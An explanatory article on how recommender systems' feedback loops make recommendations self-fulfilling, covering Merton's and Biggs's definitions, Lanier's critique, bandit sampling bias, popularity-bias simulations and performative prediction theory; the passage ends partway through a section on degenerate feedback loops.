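# Self-fulfilling recommendations: how recommender systems lose touch with what people want, and why it is hard to notice

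## What is a self-fulfilling recommendation?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks or ranks items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. The items might be films, books, news articles, strangers' posts or possible partners. Recommenders are useful when there are too many items for anyone to look through. The computer scientist Elaine Rich created an early one, Grundy, in 1979. It asked readers questions, sorted them into "stereotypes" and suggested books to match. Most later recommenders have asked few questions and relied on records of what people do.

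Those records look the same whether someone watched a film because it was at the top of the screen or because they had been looking for it. The operator (the company or team that runs the recommender) may then count the viewing as proof that the recommendation was right. If this happens often enough, neither the operator nor the viewer can tell whether the recommendations match anything the viewer wanted beforehand.

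### How a recommender works

When someone opens a video service, the program gathers candidate videos, estimates how likely the person is to respond to each, and shows the few with the highest estimates. The estimates are based on engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours, such as clicks, likes and watch time, that the operator takes as evidence of interest. One common method, collaborative filtering, works without descriptions of the items. If many customers who bought one book also bought a second, the program offers the second to the next buyer of the first. Amazon introduced a simple version in 1998, according to *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023), a study of the company's book recommendations.

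The For You feed on the social network X is a current example. X published the feed's ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The public repository, xAI's *x-algorithm*, describes a feed that draws posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, estimates the probabilities that the user will engage with each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. By choosing the weights, the operator decides how much each kind of engagement is worth. For example, if a post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and the operator weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like, the two contribute equally to the score.

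The operator then retrains the model on the new responses, and the retrained model produces the next round of recommendations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which users' choices shape the training data and the trained model influences their later choices.

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a choice, and "stated" when they ask people about it. Recommenders use both, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out a weakness in each. People misreport what they like, and the wording of a question sways their answers. Their behaviour depends on which options they see, and the recommender chooses those options.

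### Merton's prophecy, applied to a click

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which in turn "makes the originally false conception come true". His example was an invented bank, sound and prosperous in 1932, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Predicting a bank's collapse can cause it, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton added that the error then persists because the prophet cites the course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

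Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened this into two conditions. The first is that the belief must cause the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted teaches that pupil better, and the pupil does well, but would have turned out mediocre if the teacher had expected that instead. The second is that at least some of the people involved must think the belief merely reflects the facts, and so miss their own part in creating them. Biggs also loosened Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset. Sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to contradict, and then it is enough for the belief to be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would also have made itself true.

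Recommendations can be self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that if a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, and the site therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. They contrast this with traffic forecasts, which can defeat themselves because drivers who hear that a road is clear crowd onto it. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy".

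Applying the definition to recommender systems requires identifying which belief is false. A ranking model typically estimates the chance that a person will click on an item if it appears on the screen, and that estimate may be accurate. The false belief is that a high estimate means the person wants the item and would have picked it anyway. This is a belief about the person's unprompted choice, meaning what they would have chosen if the system had recommended nothing. An operator who knows that people click on whatever is in the top slot, and discounts those clicks accordingly, doesn't make this mistake, so the case fails Biggs's second condition.

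A recommendation can cause a choice without being at fault. A reader may love a novel that she would never have found alone. The prediction that she would enjoy it was true before she heard of the book, and the recommendation only introduced her to it. Her choices without the recommendation are a baseline for measuring its effect, but they do not establish what is good for her.

### Unchecked, caused, or changed

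Writers on recommenders often use "self-fulfilling" for three different situations. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) helps separate them by sorting feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters.

Suppose a video service estimates a viewer's chance of playing an opera film at 2 per cent, when the true figure is 20. The service never puts opera on the front page, so the viewer never gets the chance to play one, and the service never collects the evidence that would refute its estimate. This is a self-confirming prediction. The estimate is as wrong after a year as it was on the first day, so the prediction has not made itself true. Pagan and colleagues call the mechanism an "ML model feedback loop" (ML for machine learning), and their examples include hiring software that learns only about the candidates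 the employer hired. Such errors can be corrected by exploration, which means showing some items, often at random, to learn how users respond, even though other items are predicted to do better. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an intervention that, as a side effect, forced new data into a recommender and allowed it to correct a mismatch between its estimate of users' preferences and their true ones.

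Suppose a streaming service predicts that a viewer has a 30 per cent chance of playing a crime series, and so puts the series at the top of the page. Of similar viewers who get this recommendation, 30 per cent play the series, but only 5 per cent would have played it otherwise. The prediction was wrong about what these viewers would have watched on their own, and it came true because the service acted on it. This makes it a self-fulfilling prediction. Pagan and colleagues call this an "outcome feedback loop" and give the example of a lender who judges a borrower risky, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. Collecting more data of the same kind will not expose the error, because the new records will also match the prediction. Withholding the recommendation from some viewers at random would expose it by revealing the gap of 25 percentage points.

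After a winter of watching recommended crime series, the viewer may come to like them and search for them unprompted, even on a rival service. Pagan and colleagues call this kind of change in taste an "individual feedback loop"; their example is a reader whose political opinions shift with the news articles a recommender supplies. Withholding recommendations now would not reveal the change, because the viewer would choose crime series anyway. To detect it, someone would need observations of the viewer from before the winter, or of similar people whom the service never steered. Operators may also have a reason to cause such changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training a recommender for long-run results creates a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. It proposes measuring these shifts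 against how users' tastes would have drifted without the system.

Pagan and colleagues add that watch time depends on what the recommender offered, so a user's recorded profile can shift while the user's interests stay the same. A profile that fills up with crime series is therefore weak evidence that the viewer has become a crime enthusiast. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems* warns that when a model is retrained repeatedly, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

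### Lanier's argument

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, made this uncertainty central to a wider complaint in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk published by the website Edge. He was responding to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that intelligent machines might destroy humanity. Lanier thought the more immediate danger was that people credit software with more insight than it has. His argument about recommenders has five steps.

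1. People accept what a recommender tells them about themselves because they have nothing to compare it with. "There's no baseline", and trusting such advice is "bad personal science".
2. The system bases its suggestions on other people's choices. If most of those people grew up inside the system and were responding to whatever it offered them, too little new information enters for even an ideal algorithm to do anything meaningful.
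3. A system in that position does not find out which recommendations would have worked had it not intervened. It measures "which manipulations work".
4. Nobody can find the border between measurement and manipulation, because these systems have become too universal.
5. The result is "a mass incompetence". Lanier contrasts it with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and speaks of a rise of nonsense more than a rise of evil.

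Lanier's "manipulation" can happen without anyone intending harm; he remarks that shopping and dating have always involved a little of it. He uses "incompetence" to mean that people cannot know whether recommendations come "from anything real" or from prophecies that a system has fulfilled for itself. "Loss of judgement" is a fair name for this, although Lanier does not mean that people lose a skill they once had.

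Lanier's examples illustrate different steps. Netflix illustrates the first, easy acceptance, and has little to do with contaminated data. As he described it in 2014, Netflix had few films available for streaming, and its recommendations distracted customers from the small selection. Customers still thought the engine was intelligent because much of what it offered was fine. Lanier did not blame the company, because he considered theatrical illusion its business. Amazon illustrates the fourth step. Lanier said there is "no way to know" whether its engine is more a measuring device or more a manipulator. He would erase his history on a site, or keep several personas there, to get some sense of the alternatives.

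As a remedy, Lanier proposed an "observatory" that "could observe in peace", meaning a source of data on people whom the system's recommendations have not influenced. He gave no design for one, but operators can approximate it, for instance by withholding recommendations from some users.

He was also less alarmed than the phrase "mass incompetence" suggests. He allowed that letting an algorithm choose one's dates is probably no stupider than the way young people chose before the internet. The problem he called serious was the economic one of not paying the translators and others whose work supplies the data. But he also said that if people pick their books using a recommendation engine that never goes back to people it hasn't influenced, the whole thing "doesn't mean anything anymore".

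Almost twenty years earlier, Lanier had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. His 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* attacked "intelligent agents", programs that were supposed to learn a person's interests and assemble, for example, a custom morning newspaper. He argued that users defer to the program because it is supposed to be smart, begin to think of it as a person and then of themselves as something like it, and end up keeping to behaviour that fits its model of them. "You change yourself in order to make the agent look smart," he wrote, and you do this by making yourself dumb. His evidence was anecdotal, mainly that he had seen people contort themselves to take notes on Apple's Newton, an early handheld computer.

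That story does not involve contaminated data. The problem can arise with one person using one program, because the person defers to it. But the essay already contains the missing comparison. Lanier argued that a person who accepts a theory of what he is can "never know what might have been" and so cannot test the theory. He also proposed a remedy that the 2014 talk leaves out, which is to let users see and edit the profile. He thought the program would then no longer be an agent at all, since a program that the user understands and controls is simply a tool.

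### Leek's restatement

In *Temperature Zero for Culture*, the data scientist Lauren Leek (2026) gives the argument a statistical form. She asks why ever more data about individuals should go with ever more sameness. She imagines forty options and an algorithm that repeatedly predicts what people want, shows them more of it, records what they pick and updates its predictions. The leading option gets more exposure, so more people pick it, and the model's confidence in it rises. Within a few dozen rounds, one option dominates a catalogue that started out almost even.

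Leek attributes the pull towards the average to the way designers score errors. Designers train many models to minimise average squared error, and the guess that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes. If a viewer is equally likely to give a film one star or five, the best guess by that standard is three, a rating this viewer would never give. Uncertainty therefore pulls predictions towards the middle. Leek concludes that more data will not help, but the mathematics doesn't support this. The best guess is the mean for people with this viewer's history, and a richer history can move that mean well away from the average for all viewers.

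Leek argues that such a system doesn't have to be right about people, so long as they listen to it. A recommender that predicts poorly what someone would love in a varied world can predict very well what they will click in the narrower world it has made. Much like Lanier, Leek concludes that people can no longer separate what they wanted from "what the system made easy to want". Pluralistic's *Model collapse*, an admiring response from Cory Doctorow's newsletter, quotes this conclusion.

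Her evidence is suggestive. Leek compared the food outlets on 640 London high streets and found that two streets picked at random share almost half their mix of cuisines, and that the streets with the fewest chains are the most distinctive. She connects this with the software that chains such as the bakery Gail's use to choose new sites, but her comparison includes no data from before such software existed. According to Pluralistic, she also reports that 380 of about 38,000 films attract 40 per cent of the ratings in a public collection. Hits dominated cinema long before recommender systems, so this figure also needs to be compared with earlier ones.

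### Which steps can be tested

Lanier's first step is about people, and an experimenter can test it by giving them poor or random recommendations labeled as personal and seeing whether they notice. The second step is about how many of people's choices follow from recommendations, and how many of those choices they would have made anyway. Platform records can help estimate both numbers.

The natural way to test the third step is the design Biggs describes for schools. Researchers pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these pupils have unusual promise, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. Online, researchers can show people a false recommendation or a false popularity ranking and see whether their choices shift to match it.

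The fourth step, the border, has a formal counterpart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error that a new model makes after launch into two parts. Write φ for the model now running, θ for its replacement, D(φ) and D(θ) for the data that people generate under each, and Risk for average error. Then:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error on people as they behave today, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "learning". The bracket is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently once the new model is in place. Making it negative is "steering", where predictions improve because people's behaviour has changed. A firm that can change behaviour this way has what researchers call performative power, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the firm can use it to push populations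 towards outcomes more profitable for itself.

In principle, an operator can estimate both terms if nothing else changes in the meantime. But the baseline is people who used the previous model and had already been steered by it. Switching recommendations off for a random group gives a cleaner baseline, though these people have still had years of recommendations. Lanier's uninfluenced population is a stricter baseline than either because it excludes people whose tastes recommendations have already changed.

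Researchers can measure only part of the fifth step. They can test whether users can tell suitable recommendations from arbitrary ones, and how widespread any failure is. To test the claim that the whole system has stopped meaning anything, someone must first specify what a meaningful recommendation would match, such as what the person would choose unprompted or how the person judges the recommendation afterwards.

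## How does a recommender go wrong by learning from its own results?

Suppose a streaming service has two new films. In an ordinary position on the screen, 10 per cent of viewers would click on film A and 12 per cent on film B, but the service doesn't know this. It shows each film 20 times. By luck A gets 3 clicks and B gets 1, so the service estimates their click rates at 15 and 5 per cent. From then on, it always shows the film with the higher estimate.

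The service now shows only film A. With more showings, A's estimate falls from 15 per cent and settles near 10, which is correct. B's estimate stays at 5 per cent, less than half the true figure, because the service never shows B again. For every 100 showings, the service gets about two fewer clicks than it would have by showing B. An engineer who compares predictions with new results will find that they agree well, because all the new results are about A.

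This mistake can easily start by chance, since A will be ahead of B about one time in three after 20 showings each. Chance is much less likely to correct it. For A's estimate to drop straight to 5 per cent, the next 40 viewers would all have to ignore the film, and the probability of that is about 1.5 per cent. The longer A has been running, the more viewers in a row would have to ignore it.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

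If luck had instead made B look better than it was, the service would have shown B more often, and the extra showings would have corrected the estimate. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this asymmetry is general. They assume that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and that an option's record doesn't affect the choice among the others. The average result recorded for each option then tends to fall below its true value, unless the number of times the system tries the option doesn't depend on its results.

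They work out the size of the error for a very small case. A service shows two films once each, then gives a third showing to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. If μA and μB are the true click rates, the expected errors in the recorded averages are:

error for A = −½ μA(1 − μA)μB

error for B = −½ μB(1 − μB)(1 − μA)

With true rates of 10 and 12 per cent, the recorded averages are about 9.5 per cent for A and 7.2 per cent for B. The better film looks worse, largely because of the tie-breaking rule. B gets a second showing only if its first gets a click, and the second showing usually lowers its average. If the first showing gets no click, B isn't shown again and its average stays at zero.

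This can happen even if the service keeps showing a film, but less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) generalises the hot stove effect, which psychologists named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. If a poor start leads to even slightly fewer later trials, it keeps more weight in the final average than a good start would.

Computer scientists call such choices "multi-armed bandit" problems, after slot machines, and call the rule of always picking the current favourite "greedy". *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when the greedy rule gets stuck. It can get stuck on a "decoy", a false account of the options that correctly predicts how well its own favourite does, although another option is better. "A gets 10 per cent and B gets 5" is a decoy. Wherever a decoy exists, the greedy rule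 has some chance, possibly very small, of settling on it permanently.

There is no decoy if knowing the favourite's true rate is enough to show that it isn't the best, but operators rarely know enough about films to draw that conclusion. For example, if the service knew that the two films' rates added up to 22 per cent, learning that A's was 10 per cent would show that B's was 12, and the service would switch to B.

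The two-film example also makes the greedy rule look worse than it often is. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) finds that the greedy rule can beat more careful methods when there are very many options, roughly a thousand or more for a million showings. With that many films, some good ones will probably start well. Viewers then get something they like, but the service still underrates the good films that started badly, and those films still have no audience.

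### What the click log leaves out

So far a click has been a fair measure of appeal. Now suppose that recommending a film at the top of the screen adds 5 percentage points to its click rate. If the log shows 15 per cent for film A, 10 points come from liking and 5 from prominence. The log would look the same if all 15 came from liking. Showing A to another million people would measure the 15 per cent very precisely, but it wouldn't help separate liking from prominence.

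More data on B wouldn't necessarily help either. If the service showed B thousands of times in an ordinary slot, it would learn that B's rate there is 12 per cent. It would then compare that with A's 15 per cent and wrongly go on recommending A.

Missing data and prominence are separate problems, and real logs have both. The missing data are mostly about items that people never saw. Designers often treat any item a person didn't click on or buy as a rejection, but a viewer who never clicked on B may have disliked the look of it or may not have known it was there. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field, call the resulting error exposure bias.

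Prominence matters because people look at the top of a list first. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) uses a common formula in which the chance that someone notices the item in position k is proportional to 1/k^β, where β sets how steeply attention falls. If β is 0.8, the second item gets 57 per cent as much attention as the first, and the tenth gets 16 per cent. The paper calls this position bias the most prominent driver of the feedback loop. Correcting for attention alone would miss another effect that Chen and colleagues describe, which is that people who trust the recommender may overrate whatever it puts first.

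A third problem arises once the service personalises. Suppose half the audience are thriller fans, who click on A 18 per cent of the time in an ordinary slot, and the other half click 2 per cent of the time, for an average of 10. The service has learned from past clicks who the fans are, and recommends A only to them. The recommendation adds 5 points, so they click 23 per cent of the time. The others see A further down the page and still click 2 per cent of the time. Comparing the two groups suggests that recommending A adds 21 points, but 16 of those come from the existing difference in taste.

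A recommender that learns from its own results faces a problem statisticians call confounding. People's tastes influence both what the service shows them and what they click on, so the effect of showing something gets mixed up with the effect of liking it.

Asking people for ratings doesn't solve the problem, because they choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey in which users rated items picked at random. Compared with those ratings, the ones people volunteer are more often for items they like, and for items they think are very good or very bad.

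Schmit and Riquelme (2017), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, show that such ratings can stay misleading however many come in. In their model, a service publishes an average rating for each item, and each visitor adds a private liking to the published score and picks the item with the highest total. The top-rated item attracts people with no special liking for it, who give it lower ratings than its fans would, while a low-rated item attracts only its fans. This lowers the top item's average relative to the others, which is the reverse of what prominence does for film A. Their proof covers even methods that deliberately explore, as long as those methods end up relying on the plain average. It requires the two best items to be fairly close in quality, but this condition is loose. With 100 items and a one-in-50 chance that a visitor has a private liking for any given item,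 the gap can be as much as 86 per cent of what that liking is worth.

They also show that if the feedback is unbiased and visitors' tastes vary enough, visitors keep choosing different items of their own accord, and the service gets the data it needs without experimenting on anyone. In the film example, viewers who went looking for B would eventually correct the system's estimate of it. But this depends on people using their own judgement. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) points out that users tend to follow accurate recommendations blindly, and that a simple system then stops learning. Choices people make against its advice are more informative.

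### Popularity grows with each retraining

After 1,000 more showings of A in the top slot, the log holds about 153 clicks on A and still only one on B. A collaborative filter matches people with overlapping histories. Almost any new viewer will have something in common with one of A's 153 viewers, but hardly anyone will have much in common with B's single viewer. So the filter will recommend A to people who had nothing to do with the original accident, and their clicks will go into the next round of training.

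Popularity bias, as Chen and colleagues define it, means recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a simple account of how it builds up. Suppose the log has N records, and the average record is of an item with popularity P. The recommended items are more popular than that by an amount θ, and users accept K of them. After the next update, the average is:

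new P = P + Kθ / (N + K)

For example, suppose a log holds 1,000 records of films that average 100 viewers each. If users accept 100 recommendations for films that average 120 viewers, the log's average rises to about 101.8. The next model trains on that log, and if the films it recommends are again more popular than the log's average, the average rises again. Whether θ stays positive depends on the algorithm rather than the formula, so Mansoury and colleagues tested three algorithms.

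The simulation used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. It compared three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films to everyone, one looked for users with similar ratings, and one, called BPR, learned to rank the films a user had rated above those they hadn't. Each of the 20 rounds involved training a model, giving every user a list, simulating which films they picked and adding those to their profiles. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, most steeply under BPR, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell.

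The mix of genres in people's profiles also moved away from its starting point, more so for women than for men. Men made up 72 per cent of the users and gave 75 per cent of the ratings, so films that men had rated dominated the recommendations. Women's profiles drifted towards the original overall average, and the difference between the sexes shrank. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in how the system represents people, not in what people like.

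Some of that drift comes from how the study simulated choice. The probability that a user picked a film depended only on its place in the list, so a simulated woman who disliked war films was as likely as anyone else to pick one ranked first. The study shows what happens to the records when people follow the ranking. Real users can reject films they dislike, so it probably overstates how far the profiles of choosier people would move.

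Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, simulated 1,000 users who clicked only on items they noticed and liked. Because the simulation specified which users liked each item, they could measure whether popular items reached a larger share of the people who would like them than unpopular items did. Under a standard collaborative filter called matrix factorisation, this imbalance, known as popularity bias, rose quickly and stayed nearly as high as under a simple ranking by clicks, although the filter produced far more clicks. The bias grew even though Zhu and colleagues had corrected the training data for item position, using the same attention formula that governed the simulated users.

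To isolate the loop's effect, they trained another copy of the filter only on clicks from random lists. Its popularity bias also rose, but much more slowly. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from real differences in audience size and from the filter's tendency to favour items with more data, and that the loop makes it worse. The random lists supplied much less data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the loop's effect.

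### A hundred simulated users

The best-known simulation of the loop, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), instead tests whether people's behaviour becomes more alike than their tastes justify. It has 100 users with fixed tastes and adds ten new items at every step. Each item has a true value, or utility, for each user. At every step, each user picks one item they haven't picked before, based on what they know of its value and on its place in the list. Their attention falls off down the list at the β of 0.8 used above.

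Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. Four were realistic: one ranked items by popularity, one matched item descriptions to users, one used matrix factorisation and one used friends' choices. The other two were benchmarks, a random recommender and an ideal one that used each item's true value to each user. In one version of the experiment, each system collected data on user behaviour for 50 steps, trained once and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it collected data for ten steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90.

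They needed the ideal recommender as a baseline because two people with the same taste ought to end up with many of the same films. To measure similarity, they paired each user with the user the system considered most similar, and divided the number of items both had picked by the number picked by at least one of them. Two users with ten items each, five of them shared, would score 5/15, or 0.33. They then subtracted the score the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

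When the recommenders were trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly more alike than under the ideal, then returned to the ideal level. When they were trained repeatedly, behaviour became more alike than under the ideal for every recommender except the random one, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility.

This happens through a version of the film A mistake. Two users pick the same item partly because the system put it near the top of both their lists. The retrained system treats the shared pick as evidence of shared taste and gives the two users more similar lists, which leads to more shared picks. The extra similarity comes from what they were both shown, so it doesn't bring either of them closer to what they value. Since each user picks only one item per step, an item picked for its position also takes the place of one that might have suited them better.

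Under every algorithm, the users who got the least utility compared with the ideal were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their assigned neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users have unusual tastes. Matrix factorisation describes each user with a short list of numbers, and it treats a taste that those numbers capture badly as a more common one.

The experiment is a limited test of a recommender's benefits because it assumes that users already know, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value before picking it. The recommender could help them by moving good items up the list, but it could add very little to what they knew about an item. Real recommenders often introduce people to things they know nothing about, and the model mostly leaves out that benefit.

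### How far the results hold up

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (*T-RECS*, 2021) rebuilt Chaney's simulation from the published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender. They got similar results, including much more homogenisation with repeated training. But they had to try several interpretations of details the description left unclear, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after the step in which it first appeared.

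In a second paper, *Simulation as Experiment*, the same group (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that it had at first mistakenly paired users by their true tastes instead of by the system's estimate of them. The change affected only one line among hundreds, but it reversed the result for two algorithms: matrix factorisation and content matching now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

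The two results can both be right. If a recommender misjudges who resembles whom, it will make people with little in common behave more alike, which raises the first measure, but fail to do the same for people who really are alike, which lowers the second. If so, Chaney's simulation is better evidence that retraining sorts people wrongly than that it makes everyone the same. It does offer some evidence of general sameness, because when Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, all the recommenders except the random one made behaviour more alike than the ideal, and the popularity ranking did so most.

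Winecoff and colleagues compare simulations like this to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a city. Such a model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not how much of the pattern on a real platform comes from that mechanism, because the researcher chose how the simulated people behave. In Chaney's model, for instance, tastes never change.

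Newer simulations start from real purchase histories, and their results are less uniform. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) states the usual view, that the loop makes popular items more dominant and recommendations for disadvantaged groups worse over time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran eight algorithms on data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm, retraining them monthly for two simulated years and varying how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. On Amazon, one algorithm raised it from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when users always followed them. On Last.fm, concentration changed little, and an algorithm that recommends items similar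 to a user's past choices sent new listeners to obscure artists.

The same team had reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied. Their newer paper revises this. Variety fell in every group during the simulation, although at the end of the two years, users who followed more recommendations often had more varied histories than those who followed fewer, especially on Last.fm.

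Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the fall to the feedback loop. Yet it also occurred when users never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When these simulated users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they considered were already popular with everyone, and another 40 per cent were items they had often bought before. People who choose that way will tend to narrow their habits even without recommendations.

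## When does the loop run away, and when does it settle?

So far, a place at the top of the screen has added a fixed amount to a film's click rate. Suppose instead that the boost depends on the forecast, because the service displays a film more prominently when it expects more clicks. For one film, the relation is:

click rate = 0.06 + 0.4 × forecast

If the forecast is zero, the service does not promote the film, and 6 per cent of viewers click on it, which is the unprompted rate.

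The service starts with a forecast of 6 per cent, which would be right if it left the film alone. But it acts on the forecast, and the click rate rises to 8.4 per cent. After retraining on the new clicks, it forecasts 8.4, and the rate rises to 9.4. Another round of retraining brings the rate to 9.7. The rate approaches 10 per cent, where it equals the forecast. An engineer who compares the two will then find no error, although 4 of the 10 points exist only because the service acted on its forecast.

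The forecast also settles at 10 per cent when the first guess is far off. Starting from 50, it falls to 26, then 16.4, then 12.6, because each retraining leaves 40 per cent of the gap between the forecast and 10.

### Responses stronger than one for one

The loop settles because raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the click rate by less than one point. If the click rate rose by 1.5 points instead of 0.4, successive rounds of retraining would take the forecast from 6 per cent to 15, 28.5, 48.8 and 79.1 per cent. The next forecast would be 125 per cent, which is impossible, so a response this steep must eventually flatten.

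An S-shaped response is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Suppose the film's click rate is 6 per cent for any forecast up to 8 per cent, because the service leaves it deep in the catalogue. Between 8 and 14, each extra point of forecast raises the click rate by two points. Once the forecast reaches 14, the film has the top slot and the click rate stays at 18 per cent.

If the first forecast is 9 per cent, the click rate is 8. The next forecast is therefore 8, and the rate falls to 6 and stays there. If the first forecast is 11, the rate goes to 12, then 14, then 18. A forecast of exactly 10 would also produce a click rate of 10, but any small deviation from 10 doubles with each retraining until the forecast reaches one of the flat parts. Two identical films can end up with click rates of 6 and 18 per cent because their first forecasts differed by two points, and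 both final forecasts are correct.

In the earlier two-film example, further showings corrected film A's lucky start, but here they make the lucky estimate true. The operator wouldn't discover this through a cautious experiment either. If they lowered the forecast from 18 to 16, the click rate would stay at 18, and the forecast would seem to have no effect on clicks.

### Stable and optimal predictions

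Hardt and Mendler-Dünner worked out the general theory in 2020 with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they distinguish two things a modeller might mean by a good prediction.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces. In the notation used earlier, where D(θ) is the data that people generate under model θ, a stable model θs satisfies:

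Risk(θs, D(θs)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θs)) for every θ

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once people had responded to it:

Risk(θo, D(θo)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

In the first film example, the stable forecast is 10 per cent, but the optimal forecast is zero. "Optimal" here means only that the forecast has the lowest average squared error, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. That error is 0.09 at 10 per cent and 0.06 at zero. A forecast of zero is wrong about every viewer who clicks, but few viewers click because the forecast keeps the film out of sight. The error doesn't measure whether viewers would have enjoyed the film.

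The optimal forecast can also be too high. One example in the 2020 paper is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. If that chance is 0.6 + 0.2 × forecast, the stable forecast is 75 per cent, and it is correct. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Overstating the chance pushes the coin further from 50–50, which makes it easier to predict, and this reduces error by more than the overstatement adds. In both examples, the optimum reduces error by changing the outcome, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later called steering.

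Ordinary retraining doesn't look for the optimum. It repeatedly fits the latest data, so if it settles at all, it settles on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles on a single stable model, wherever it starts, if:

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the error score. A large γ means the error rises steeply on either side of the best model. A large β means the slope of the error can change sharply when the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the multiplier for the first film is its sensitivity, 0.4.

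If the condition fails, retraining may cycle without settling. One of their examples works like a beach that everyone visits when the forecast is below half full and nobody visits otherwise. A forecast of "empty" fills the beach, so the next forecast is "full", which empties it, and the two forecasts alternate forever. The optimal forecast is exactly half full, even though it is wrong every day. The S-shaped film also fails the condition, because its sensitivity is 2 in the steep part, but its forecast still settles, though without the guarantee that there is only one value it can settle on.

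Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond weakly and the error score is steep enough. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, a stable model need not be optimal and an optimal model need not be stable. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal and propose methods for seeking the optimum directly. This may not be an improvement for a recommender, since the optimum in the film example was to hide the film.

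The 2020 theory assumes that launching the same model twice produces the same behaviour. Under that assumption, the film's click rate would return to 6 per cent if the service stopped promoting it. The assumption is a poor fit for a viewer who spent a winter watching crime series and now searches for them unprompted.

### When tastes move

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a viewer's interest in each item as a number, positive for liking and negative for disliking, that can change whenever the service shows the item. They call the viewer's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, however large. Degeneracy is weak if the distance can keep falling back below a limit after exceeding it, and strong if the distance eventually stays above every limit.

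The paper's two theorems concern one item that the service keeps showing forever. Under the first, interest degenerates weakly if a showing always has a chance of raising interest when interest is above some threshold, and always has a chance of lowering it when interest is below that threshold. This is because a long enough run of changes in one direction will carry interest past any given limit, and such a run is certain to happen if the showings never end.

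This condition is very mild, so the conclusion is modest. The condition holds even for some viewers whose interest tends to return to normal, as long as chance can still push it further out, whatever its current level. Such a viewer's interest might stay close to its starting point nearly all the time.

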